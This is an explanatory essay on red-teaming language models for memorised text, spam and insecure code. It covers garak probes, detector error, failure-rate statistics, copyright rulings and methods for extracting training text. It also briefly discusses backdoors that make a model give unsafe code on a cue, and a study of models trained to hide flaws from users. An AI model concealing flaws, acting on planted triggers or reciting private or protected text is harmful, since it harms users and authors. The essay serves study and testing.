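# Memorisation, spam and vulnerable code as behaviours to red-team in language models

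## Red teaming and the three behaviours

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and computer code, much of it from the internet, and usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The same model can draft a letter, summarise a contract or write a web page, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do once thousands of people use it. Red teaming is one response to this difficulty, in which testers deliberately search for inputs that make a model behave in unwanted ways. They call the model under test the target model.

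In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the term "red teaming" to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and then to computer security. They also compared six public exercises on AI systems, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what its results should decide. Crowdworkers with limited time tended to return to the harms that were easiest to produce, which may have left harder ones untested. Knowing that a model was red-teamed is therefore not very informative unless one also knows which behaviour the testers looked for, what inputs they used and what they counted as a failure.

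Red teamers test whether a language model repeats training text, writes spam or produces code with security holes. Each of these three behaviours needs a different kind of check, but all the checks rely on a few facts about how a model generates text.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

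P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, it is about 60%. It is therefore unusual for a model to give a long, specific passage a high probability, and measurements of memorisation build on this.

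The software usually picks the next token partly at random. In nucleus sampling, for instance, it draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, say 95%. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, while at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a compliant answer on the next, so one clean reply is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

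### Generate, reply, detect

Most automated red teaming follows a scheme that Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out in three steps:

1. Generate test cases, meaning inputs that might provoke the behaviour.
2. Give each one to the target model and collect its reply.
3. Apply a detector to find the replies that show the behaviour.

A detector is the rule, program or person that makes that last decision. It might be a classifier trained to recognise offensive language, or a few lines of code that search for strings in the format of a US social security number.

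The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the main subject was offensive language. A second copy of Gopher wrote the test cases. In the simplest version, the team prompted it to continue a list of questions to ask someone, which produced half a million distinct questions. The team then tried to make the questions more effective by putting ones that had already worked into the prompt as examples, by training the question-writing model on such questions, and finally by using reinforcement learning, a form of training that here rewarded the model whenever its question drew an offensive reply. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from ordinary text and repeating the same question.

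The scheme has lasted because its steps can be changed separately. Perez and colleagues could look for leaked training text in the replies to the same half-million questions by changing the detector. People can also do the generation step, and they find different things. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply, 37 never occurred in an earlier dataset of conversations in which paid testers had provoked chatbots.

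### Three behaviours, three kinds of detector

A model has memorised a piece of training text when it encodes that particular text, as shown by the unusually high probability it assigns to it. Extraction means getting the model to output the text, word for word or nearly so. Testers usually give the model the opening of a training passage (the prefix) and check whether it produces the rest (the suffix). Detecting a match requires a copy of the original text.

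Spam means unsolicited messages sent in bulk, whether or not they are fraudulent, so a truthful advertisement sent to a million strangers is spam. Phishing means deceptive messages meant to obtain money, credentials or access. Phishing messages can also be spam, but a forged invoice written for one accountant hardly is. The text of a message does not show whether it is unsolicited or sent in bulk, so detecting spam requires judging what the message is for, often from the request that produced it.

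Vulnerable code is code with a weakness that an attacker could exploit. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a numbered catalogue of these weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, where a program puts a user's input into a database command without neutralising it, so a hostile user can run their own commands. Testers can use the catalogue to report that a program contains CWE-89, and others can check. A detector may read the source code or run the program, but either way it examines a property of the program rather than its resemblance to earlier text.

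| Behaviour | Who bears the harm | Must the user ask for it? | What the detector examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating training text | Authors, and people whose details are in the training text | No, though a user can try to provoke it | A match with known text |
| Writing spam | The people who receive it | Usually yes | The purpose of the message, which takes a judgement |
| Producing vulnerable code | The user who runs the code, and anyone who relies on the software | No; the user normally wants code that works | A property of the program |

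The middle column affects how to design a test. Testers hope a model will refuse a request for spam, but a refusal would be a poor reply to a request for a login page, where they hope for a page without vulnerabilities.

### garak, a scanner with tests in all three areas

garak, short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, is a free scanner whose code sits in the chip maker NVIDIA's public repository. Its parts map neatly onto the three steps. "Probes" supply the test cases, a "generator" is the connection to the target model, and "detectors" score the replies, garak's reference manual explains; a further component, the evaluator, turns the scores into a report. Each probe aims at a single kind of vulnerability, according to garak's *Vulnerability probes*, and may send thousands of prompts.

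For memorisation, garak has probes that use passages from the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, the Harry Potter books and other literature. Some prompt the model to complete an excerpt and others to fill in a missing name. To check completions, garak uses a simple text match on the start of the reply. These completion tests are a small but direct version of the prefix-and-suffix test.

garak's spam probe tries to make the model output a fixed string, the Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email. Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE* provides this string so that administrators can check that a mail filter is working. If the string comes through, garak counts this as evidence that nothing is scanning the application's output for spam. The probe doesn't test whether the model would write a persuasive unsolicited message, because it never asks for one. A companion probe for phishing works the same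 way, and both are off by default.

For code, garak checks whether generated programs import packages that do not exist, in seven programming languages. An attacker who notices that models keep inventing a certain package name can publish malicious software under it, and the next user who runs such code installs it. This is only one of many possible weaknesses in generated code, and the list of probes in the project description for version 0.15.0 includes no test that checks code against CWE types in general. A clean garak scan therefore leaves most spam behaviour and most code weaknesses untested.

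### When the detector is wrong

A detector can err in two directions. A false positive is a harmless reply that it flags, and a false negative is a failure that it misses. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* gives the two standard measures, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. False positives reduce precision more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 1,000 are failures, and the detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones. It flags about 59 replies, 50 of them wrongly. The tester reports a failure rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 1%, and precision is 15%. If half the replies were failures, the same detector would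 have a precision of about 95%, so precision measured on a balanced benchmark cannot be assumed to hold for a rare behaviour.

Perez and colleagues point out that testers can lower the score at which a classifier flags a reply, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. They suggest having a person check the replies that a weak classifier flags.

Even a detector that seems purely factual can produce false positives and false negatives. garak checks whether a package exists by looking it up in a saved list, and the default list for Python dates from October 2024. It will therefore wrongly flag a genuine Python package first published in 2025. garak also comes with a warning that it may miss an invented name if somebody has since published a package under it. The missed names could include those already registered by attackers, which are the most important to catch.

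In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scored the same replies twice, once with garak's default detectors, most of which match fixed patterns, and once with a language model that followed a general description of a successful attack. The two scores differed for more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and for more than half of replies in six. Changing the detector alone could move the reported success rates by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

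Disagreement alone does not show which detector is wrong, and a general rubric may measure something slightly different from a specialised rule. Erez and colleagues therefore used another language model as a third judge and checked it against some human labels. By that standard, their approach raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the reference judgements come from a model, but the difference is too large to ignore.

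### A failure rate belongs to a set of inputs

A failure rate is an average over a set of inputs, and it changes when the set changes. The Gopher chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the half-million plainly generated questions, but to more than 40% of the questions tuned by reinforcement learning. The chatbot and the detector were the same in both cases. Of the tuned questions, 78% contained the word "invisible", because the tuning had favoured asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which often drew offensive replies.

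The 40% shows that an automated search can find a line of questioning that often draws offensive replies. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would get such a reply, because the search concentrated on inputs that make the model fail. The 3.7% doesn't estimate this either, because the questions came from a language model rather than from real users. To estimate the rate for ordinary use, a tester needs a sample of what people actually type.

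The measured failure rate also depends on how failures are counted. The *Reporting* page for garak distinguishes the share of all replies that fail from the share of prompts that produce at least one failure in k tries. If each of five prompts fails once in five tries, the first rate is 20% and the second is 100%. The first is suited to questions about typical replies, while the second is more useful when an attacker can keep trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities, and so do not support the conclusions about relative safety drawn from them.

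### What zero failures allows one to say

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failures. The true rate, p, need not be zero. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3% (0.299% before rounding). If the model failed on 0.3% of such inputs, 1,000 tests would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would have 3,000 failures daily.

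The bound assumes that the detector misses nothing. If it catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. A hundred prompts run ten times each at temperature zero give about as much information as a hundred tests, so the bound is nearer 3% than 0.3%. Finally, the bound covers only inputs like the ones in the test, and an attacker can choose others. Perez and colleagues likewise say that finding no failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

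Small samples leave the failure rate uncertain. The AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of such reports, includes a garak run on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (AVID, 2026). The model passed all 30 *New York Times* completion tests and scored 100. If the tests are treated as independent, the formula shows that this result is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. On fill-in-the-blank tests with *Guardian* articles, the database records 3 hits in 9 for the same model, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 70%.

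## Why each behaviour counts as a failure

A failure rate is worth measuring only if the behaviour is a failure, and people can dispute that for memorisation, spam and vulnerable code. A model does what the user wants when it recites the opening of *Frankenstein* on request, drafts a sales email, or writes a deliberately vulnerable login page for a security class. Testers have to settle such disputes before they build a detector, because they need to know which outputs it should flag.

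### Private details and hidden sources

Developers take much of their training text from the web, which is full of names, addresses and phone numbers. *Securing Large Language Models* (Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the leakage of such details from memorisation. A model that outputs a real person's email address has leaked private data, whereas one that repeats a news headline word for word has memorised it without leaking anything private. Leakage can also happen without memorisation, when a model infers a private fact from other text, and a detector that only looks for known training text will miss it.

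Repeating personal details from a public web page still counts as a failure. The person concerned can ask the site's owner to correct or delete the page, but that doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Removing the details from the model is difficult. Abdali and colleagues cite work on "unlearning", in which developers remove vulnerable passages from the data and train again. In fine-tuned models (those trained further on a smaller set of text), this could expose other people's data that had been safe before.

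Memorised text also reveals what was in the training set. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation, in its most general sense, as being able to recover from the model whether a particular example was in its training data. Sometimes that fact is itself private. If a hospital trains a model on notes about patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a certain person's notes were in the training set learns that person's diagnosis, even if the model never repeats a line of the notes.

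Disclosing training data is a failure for a developer that wants to keep its sources confidential and for a patient whose records are revealed. But when the data includes books, disclosure can help their authors. A novelist who suspects that a company copied her work has few better places to look for evidence than the model's output.

### What courts have held about memorised text

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work, with exceptions. The most relevant American exception is fair use, which judges assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Two judges in California applied it to language models in June 2025, but neither had to decide whether fair use covers a model's output of long passages from a book.

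In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup found that training on their books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He assumed for the purposes of the motion that the models had memorised every training copy, according to *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World. This did not hurt Anthropic's case, because the authors had challenged only what went into the models. The US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, reports that Alsup noted Anthropic's use of software to keep infringing text from reaching users.

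The case has since ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, to which a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains that the settlement covers the acquisition and copying of listed books, but not model output. The authors can therefore still sue over text that Claude produces. Some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and are pursuing their own suits, The Indian Express reported in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

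In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen authors argued, among other things, that Meta's Llama models could reproduce snippets of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, called this argument a clear loser, because Llama could not generate enough of their text "to matter". Meta had further trained its models not to output memorised text, according to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Neither side's expert could get the models to output more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, according to Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

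In the standard research test, as Ahmed and colleagues describe it, the prefix and the suffix are 50 tokens each, and an exact match counts as extraction. A court's count of words and punctuation marks is not quite a count of tokens, but the two are close enough to show that an output researchers record as a success could be too short to help an author in court. A tester interested in copyright therefore has to report the length of the matches as well as their number.

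Chhabria limited his ruling to those thirteen authors and wrote that they had made the wrong arguments. In his view, the promising argument was that models trained on books will flood the market with competing books, which harms authors even if no sentence is copied. The case is still open on a different claim, that Meta helped others to infringe by uploading parts of pirated books while downloading them. In July 2026 he told the authors to wait before appealing the fair use order, Weld (2026) reported in *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'*. On 28 October he found that three newer suits against Meta were related to the case and directed their reassignment, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

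Ahmed and colleagues, who have extracted long passages of books from commercial models, point out that neither set of plaintiffs presented compelling evidence of substantial extraction. The two rulings reflect only what was in those court records, so they are weak evidence of how much memorised text other models, or even other Llama versions, would reproduce.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, but they disagreed about whether the trained model contained them. OpenAI said that its models store statistical patterns rather than texts, and that users' prompts cause the output. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich largely sided with GEMA. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simply asking for the lyrics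 of a named song was enough to get most of them back, and the songs were still recognisable despite small errors, mostly at the beginning or end.

The court found two separate acts of copying, one in the chatbot's answers and one in the model itself. It held that a text fixed as probability values is still a reproduction, Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports. It also refused to apply the European exception for text and data mining, which it read as covering temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. OpenAI appealed. The company argued that the judges had misunderstood how models work, since a model holds no copies that anyone could simply call up, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* reported in April 2026.

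The same court repeated its view on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original and still counts as a copy of it, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* contrasts this with the approach the High Court of England and Wales took in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. Suno has said it will appeal too, so the idea that a model can itself be an illegal copy rests for now on two first-instance rulings from one court.

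American law is no more settled. The first appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026 and went against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The tool returned existing passages rather than writing new text, and the court expressly distinguished it from generative models, as Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September to declare its training fair use, and the request was still pending on 5 November, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

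For a red team, the Munich and California courts differ in practice on where the failure happens. If the copy in the model is unlawful, a filter that blocks recitation hides the problem but doesn't fix it, so testers need to know what the model has encoded. If only the output matters, they need to test the whole product with its filters on. In both places, it matters how hard the testers had to try, because it is much worse for the developer if a plain question returns a protected text than if it takes a long, devious search.

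### The case for letting models memorise

Another objection is that memorisation has drawbacks but a good learner cannot avoid it. Vitaly Feldman made this argument mathematically in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). He begins by observing that natural data have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. A collection of bird photographs might have thousands of robins and a single picture of a rare warbler. A learner cannot tell whether that picture is mislabelled or is the only example so far of a kind that will appear again. If the learner ignores the picture, it will misclassify future warblers of that kind.

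The cost of ignoring such examples is roughly

extra error ≈ τ × k

where k is the number of one-off training examples that the model fails to fit, and τ is the share of future cases that one can expect to be of the same kind as a given one-off. With n training examples and a long tail, τ is of the order of 1/n. Take a million examples, 200,000 of them one-offs, and let τ be exactly one in a million. Ignoring any single one-off costs almost nothing, but ignoring all of them adds 20 percentage points of error. If only 2,000 were one-offs, the cost would be 0.2 points. The argument therefore depends on how heavy the tail is.

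Whether memorisation counts as a failure also depends on how it is defined. Feldman defines it in terms of labels. A model has memorised an example if it is much more likely to label that example correctly when the example is in the training set than when it is not. Learning that one odd picture shows a warbler is very different from reciting a page of text. A language model may need the fact on a rare web page without needing the page's exact wording. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to expect models to retain rare facts, but a much weaker reason to accept their repeating 50 tokens in a row.

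Memorisation also raises a privacy concern. Rare examples are often about a single person, so the passages a model gains most from fitting can be the ones people most want it to forget. Developers can try to avoid this by letting the model retain the text but using filters or further training to keep it out of the output. Anthropic and Meta both did something similar, and it helped them in court in California, but it would not be enough under the Munich court's reasoning.

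Reciting well-known text can be harmless, but being well known doesn't make a text free to copy. Nobody loses anything when a model quotes *Frankenstein*, whose copyright has expired, and refusing to quote it would make the model worse. Ahmed and colleagues published their full comparison for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* because both are in the public domain. The German songs were hits, which is probably why the models knew them so well, but they were all under copyright. A detector that matches text cannot distinguish a public-domain novel from a protected lyric, so testers have to record the legal status of each passage separately. Recitation of a public-domain text is still useful evidence of what the model can encode, but it shouldn't be counted as a harm.

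### Spam and the people who receive it

A model that writes spam gives the user what they asked for but harms people outside the conversation. No single message seems very harmful, but if each one wastes five seconds of its recipient's time, a million waste about 1,400 hours. Chhabria's worry about a flooded book market is similar, because a hundred thousand machine-written romances could hurt a novelist's sales even if none of them copied anything.

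Spam does harm through its volume, so the text of a single message may be blameless and can pass for ordinary marketing. Its legality also depends on more than the text, and the same message can be lawful in the United States but unlawful in Germany. The US CAN-SPAM Act allows unsolicited commercial email on certain conditions, such as accurate sender details and a working way to opt out, while European rules generally require consent before a company emails marketing to individuals.

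Helping with spam is more clearly a failure when the request is for thousands of differently worded versions, or for messages fitted to each recipient, than when it is for a single generic advertisement. That work used to take people, and it makes bulk mail harder to recognise. For a single generic advertisement, a model arguably adds little, since a template will do for the text and the spammer still needs addresses and a way to send it. A refusal then delays the spammer by only a few minutes, and it annoys every honest marketer who is refused by mistake. Testing a model with requests for one email at a time gives little evidence of whether it will help with varied or personalised spam.

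OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had focused on the risk of political influence operations, but then also found people using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products through spam. Company rules now name spam explicitly. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies list it with fraud, scams and impersonation, and Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI lists it with phishing and malware.

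Both policies group spam with dishonest practices, which makes it less clear how they apply to truthful bulk advertisements. Testers can easily write requests for obvious scams, but a model's refusal of these doesn't show how it handles unsolicited mail in general. The harder test is to request an honest advertisement and make clear that it will go to people who never asked for it. The policies seem to call for a refusal in that case, but it is also where a model is most likely to turn away a legitimate business if the request leaves it unclear whether the recipients signed up.

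### Three ways to produce insecure code

Nobody involved wants the flaw when a user asks for a login page and gets one that is open to SQL injection. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) argues that such errors are common enough to count as "a systematic failure mode" of programming with AI, rather than as untidiness to clean up later. He cites Yan and colleagues, who found that models wrote vulnerable code at rates of 9.8% to 42.1% on established benchmarks, mainly in Python. He also cites Chong and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o's code with human-written equivalents in C. Static analysis, which checks source code without running it, found 11.2% more security issues in the model's solutions to programming exercises and 7.1% more in its implementations of algorithms. The model often left out a defensive check, such as one that stops a program from writing past the end of a block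 of memory.

One could object that vulnerable code merely shows a lack of skill. Human programmers forget the same checks, and the usual remedy is training rather than red-teaming. The figures give this objection some support, since an excess of 7% to 11% over human code is modest and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

The better reason to treat careless errors as failures is how people use the code. A page with a missing check looks finished and works, so a user who cannot read code has no way to notice. Livshits observes that people who "vibe code", building software by prompting with little review, tend to accept every change the model offers. A popular model also writes code for many users, so a mistake it makes repeatedly will turn up in otherwise unrelated programs, and an attacker has to learn it only once. Livshits adds that attackers will have better models next year, so code that withstands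 an attack today may not do so then.

Testers can also partly determine whether a model lacked the skill to write secure code. They can ask for the same program again and say that it must be secure. If the missing security check now appears, the model had the knowledge and did not apply it. According to Livshits, Yan and colleagues found that a model's own hints about possible vulnerabilities could reduce the number of flaws, although many of the hints were irrelevant or wrong. At least some of the insecure code therefore came from models that could have written safer code.

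A request for insecure code is different because the user is asking for the flaw. Teachers need broken programs for students to repair, and people who build security scanners need known flaws to test them on. A model that refused all such requests would mostly inconvenience defenders. Complying becomes a problem when the person who will run the code doesn't know about the flaw, for instance because the user wants to slip it into a shared project. The program may be identical in both situations, so the detector has to assess the request, as with spam. A scan of the code alone will score a good teaching example as a failure.

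A training experiment supports treating vulnerable code as a failure when the model conceals the flaw. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. This suggests that providing flawed code openly and hiding the flaw are different behaviours for the model as well as for the user. The experiment concerns the effects of training, however, and doesn't show that answering a single malicious request is dangerous.

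Finally, someone can plant the flaw through training. Abdali and colleagues define data poisoning as the corruption of a model's training data, and a backdoor as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour on some inputs but not on ordinary ones. Neither the skill objection nor the teaching objection applies to a model that can write safe code but, on some cue, gives unsafe code to a user who didn't ask for it. Ordinary tests are also least likely to find this flaw, because the model responds normally to almost every input. Planted flaws can be hard to separate from flaws caused by carelessness. Abdali and colleagues also count accidental poisoning by negligent data suppliers, so a model that learned to write unsafe code from sloppy public code could fit either description.

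### Where public risk lists put the three behaviours

Many organisations choose what to test from a published list of risks. One of the best known is NIST AI 600-1, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. Academic surveys have their own lists. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) sorts the threats from a criminal's point of view. Abdali and colleagues divide the risks into those of ordinary use, attacks on a model and misuse of it.

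| Behaviour | NIST AI 600-1 | Mozes and colleagues | Abdali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating training text | Data privacy; intellectual property | Data memorisation | Memorising training data; copyright infringement |
| Writing spam | No heading; phishing falls under information security | No heading; the nearest is fraud, impersonation and social engineering | No heading |
| Careless flaws in code | No heading | No heading; the nearest is generating malware | Security holes in generated code |
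| Flaws planted by training | Information security | Data poisoning | Data poisoning and backdoor attacks |

The AIR 2024 taxonomy, which Zeng, Klyman and colleagues assembled from government rules and company policies, lists spam under fraud, next to scams and phishing. It thus repeats the policies' assumption that spam is a kind of deception. Because the taxonomy is based largely on lists of things users must not do, it has no obvious place for a mistake in code that a user requested in good faith.

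Memorised text appears on all these lists in some form, partly because privacy and copyright are already established areas of law. A team that based its test plan only on the NIST headings would look for leaked training text and help with phishing. It could easily finish without asking the model for a bulk advertisement or checking whether an ordinary login page it writes is vulnerable to SQL injection.

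## Memorisation measured against known training text

Memorisation is the easiest of the three behaviours to detect exactly, because researchers can compare an output directly with the training text. However, a match may only show that the text was easy to predict, since a capable model can finish a stock phrase that it never saw in training. Researchers have spent several years working out how to tell whether a match comes from memorisation or predictability.

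### Planted secrets

The cleanest test is to plant invented secrets in the training data, as Carlini, Liu and colleagues did in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), and then compare the probability the trained model gives them with the probability it gives similar text that was not planted. Suppose the planted text is a sentence that ends in a random nine-digit number. Nothing in ordinary language makes that number more likely than any other nine-digit number, so if the trained model gives it a higher probability than nearly all the others, the model learned it from the training data.

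Exposure expresses this preference as a number. The tester ranks every possible secret by the probability the model gives it, with the most probable at rank 1:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

For a billion possible numbers, the first term is about 29.9. A planted secret at rank 1 therefore has an exposure of about 29.9 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has about 19.9. A secret the model has not learned is equally likely to have any rank, so an exposure of 10 or more occurs by chance about once in 1,024 cases. Scoring a billion numbers is slow, but a tester can estimate the rank by scoring a random sample.

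Only someone who controls the training can run this test. It also measures how a training procedure treats random digits, not which real passages a finished model has memorised. For real text, testers need another way to find passages that could have been in the training data but were not.

### The prefix-and-suffix test

In the standard test on real text, testers give the model a 50-token prefix and check whether its next 50 tokens match the original exactly. They run the test at temperature zero (greedy decoding).

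Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues applied tests of this kind to the models of the time in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023). Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine summarise the findings in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025): memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data and the length of the prefix. Rates measured with 50-token prefixes therefore can't be compared with rates measured with 500-token prefixes. The effect of model size is the hardest to interpret, because larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen.

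A model can memorise a passage that it saw in only one document. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, an early open model trained on a public collection called the Pile. Their benchmark used passages that each occur once in the Pile. For each of 1,000 prefixes, they generated 20 candidate suffixes and kept the most probable one. It matched the original text exactly for 38.8% to 50.7% of the prefixes, depending only on how the software chose tokens. The passages come from an extraction competition, so neither figure is an estimate of how much of the Pile the model would repeat.

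They kept only one candidate because an outsider without the original text has to guess which candidate is genuine. More elaborate ways of choosing helped only slightly, if at all, and most did about as well as picking the most probable candidate. A tester with a copy of the text doesn't have this problem.

### From yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding produces one continuation for each prefix, so the result is either yes or no. Chatbots usually sample their tokens, so a passage that greedy decoding misses may still turn up regularly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which measures how likely the model is to produce the exact suffix. This probability, p, is the product of the suffix's 50 token probabilities, each computed given the prefix and the correct earlier tokens. One pass of the whole passage through the model yields all 50,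 so the tester doesn't have to generate any text, and the test takes about as much compute as a greedy one. It does require access to the token probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public).

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example that tests Llama 1 13B, a 2023 Meta model, on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so the standard test recorded a failure. But the exact suffix had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts.

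The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1431, this is 79% after 10 attempts and 95% after 20. Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success, c:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

When c is 95% and p is small, n is roughly 3/p. The bound for a test with no failures uses the same 3, because both calculations start from a 5% chance of seeing nothing.

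| Probability of the exact suffix in one attempt | Average probability per token, over 50 tokens | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1431 | 96% | 20 |
| 0.001 | 87% | About 3,000 |
| 0.00003 | 81% | About 100,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 38% | About 3 × 10²¹ |

The middle column shows how sensitive the result is to small changes. If the average probability per token drops from 96% to 87%, a passage that would have appeared within 20 attempts takes thousands.

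*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restates Hayes and colleagues' definition, under which a passage is extractable for a stated number of attempts and a stated chance of success. A tester has to report both numbers and the sampling settings. Many of these experiments use top-k sampling with k = 40, which draws each token from only the 40 most probable. If any token of the correct suffix falls outside those 40, the probability of generating the whole suffix is zero.

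### Nearly the same words

An exact-match test misses a page reproduced with one changed comma, though an author or a court might well call it a copy. The songs in the Munich case were recognisable despite small errors. Testers therefore also count near-verbatim matches. They usually measure these by edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

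Suppose the original is "the ship left port at dawn" and the model writes "the old ship left port at". Compared position by position, five of the six words are wrong, because the extra word shifts everything after it. The edit distance is only 2, since deleting "old" and adding "dawn" restores the original.

The near-verbatim probability of a passage is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations within the permitted distance. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact suffix and two close variants have probabilities of 0.1431, 0.1477 and 0.0671. These add up to 0.358, so more than a third of attempts produce the passage with at most small changes.

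Adding up the probabilities of all the variants is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two positions. Sampling is slow too, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

Cooper and colleagues instead adapt beam search. At each step, the software extends each partial continuation with its most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the original. The search may have dropped other close matches, so the sum is a lower bound on their total probability. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one *Gatsby* passage and Llama 2 7B, the bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples.

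The method finds much more memorised text. Counting near-verbatim matches raised the share of Wikipedia passages classed as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, a 2025 open model with a public training corpus. In some experiments, a passage with no chance of an exact match had a probability above 0.85 of being reproduced near-verbatim. A filter that blocked only exact copies would miss these near-verbatim outputs.

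### Models that do not write from left to right

The prefix-and-suffix test suits models that write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Luo and colleagues extended probabilistic extraction to diffusion models and found that, given only a prefix, these models leaked substantially less personal information than left-to-right models. Exact recovery became more likely when the model filled in fewer tokens per step, since it could predict each new token from more of the correct text.

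Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, object that prompting a diffusion language model with only a prefix uses just part of what it can do. They fine-tuned two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on known documents and then revealed different parts of each passage. Revealing 25 tokens at each end of a passage recovered up to three times as many exact passages as revealing 50 at the beginning.

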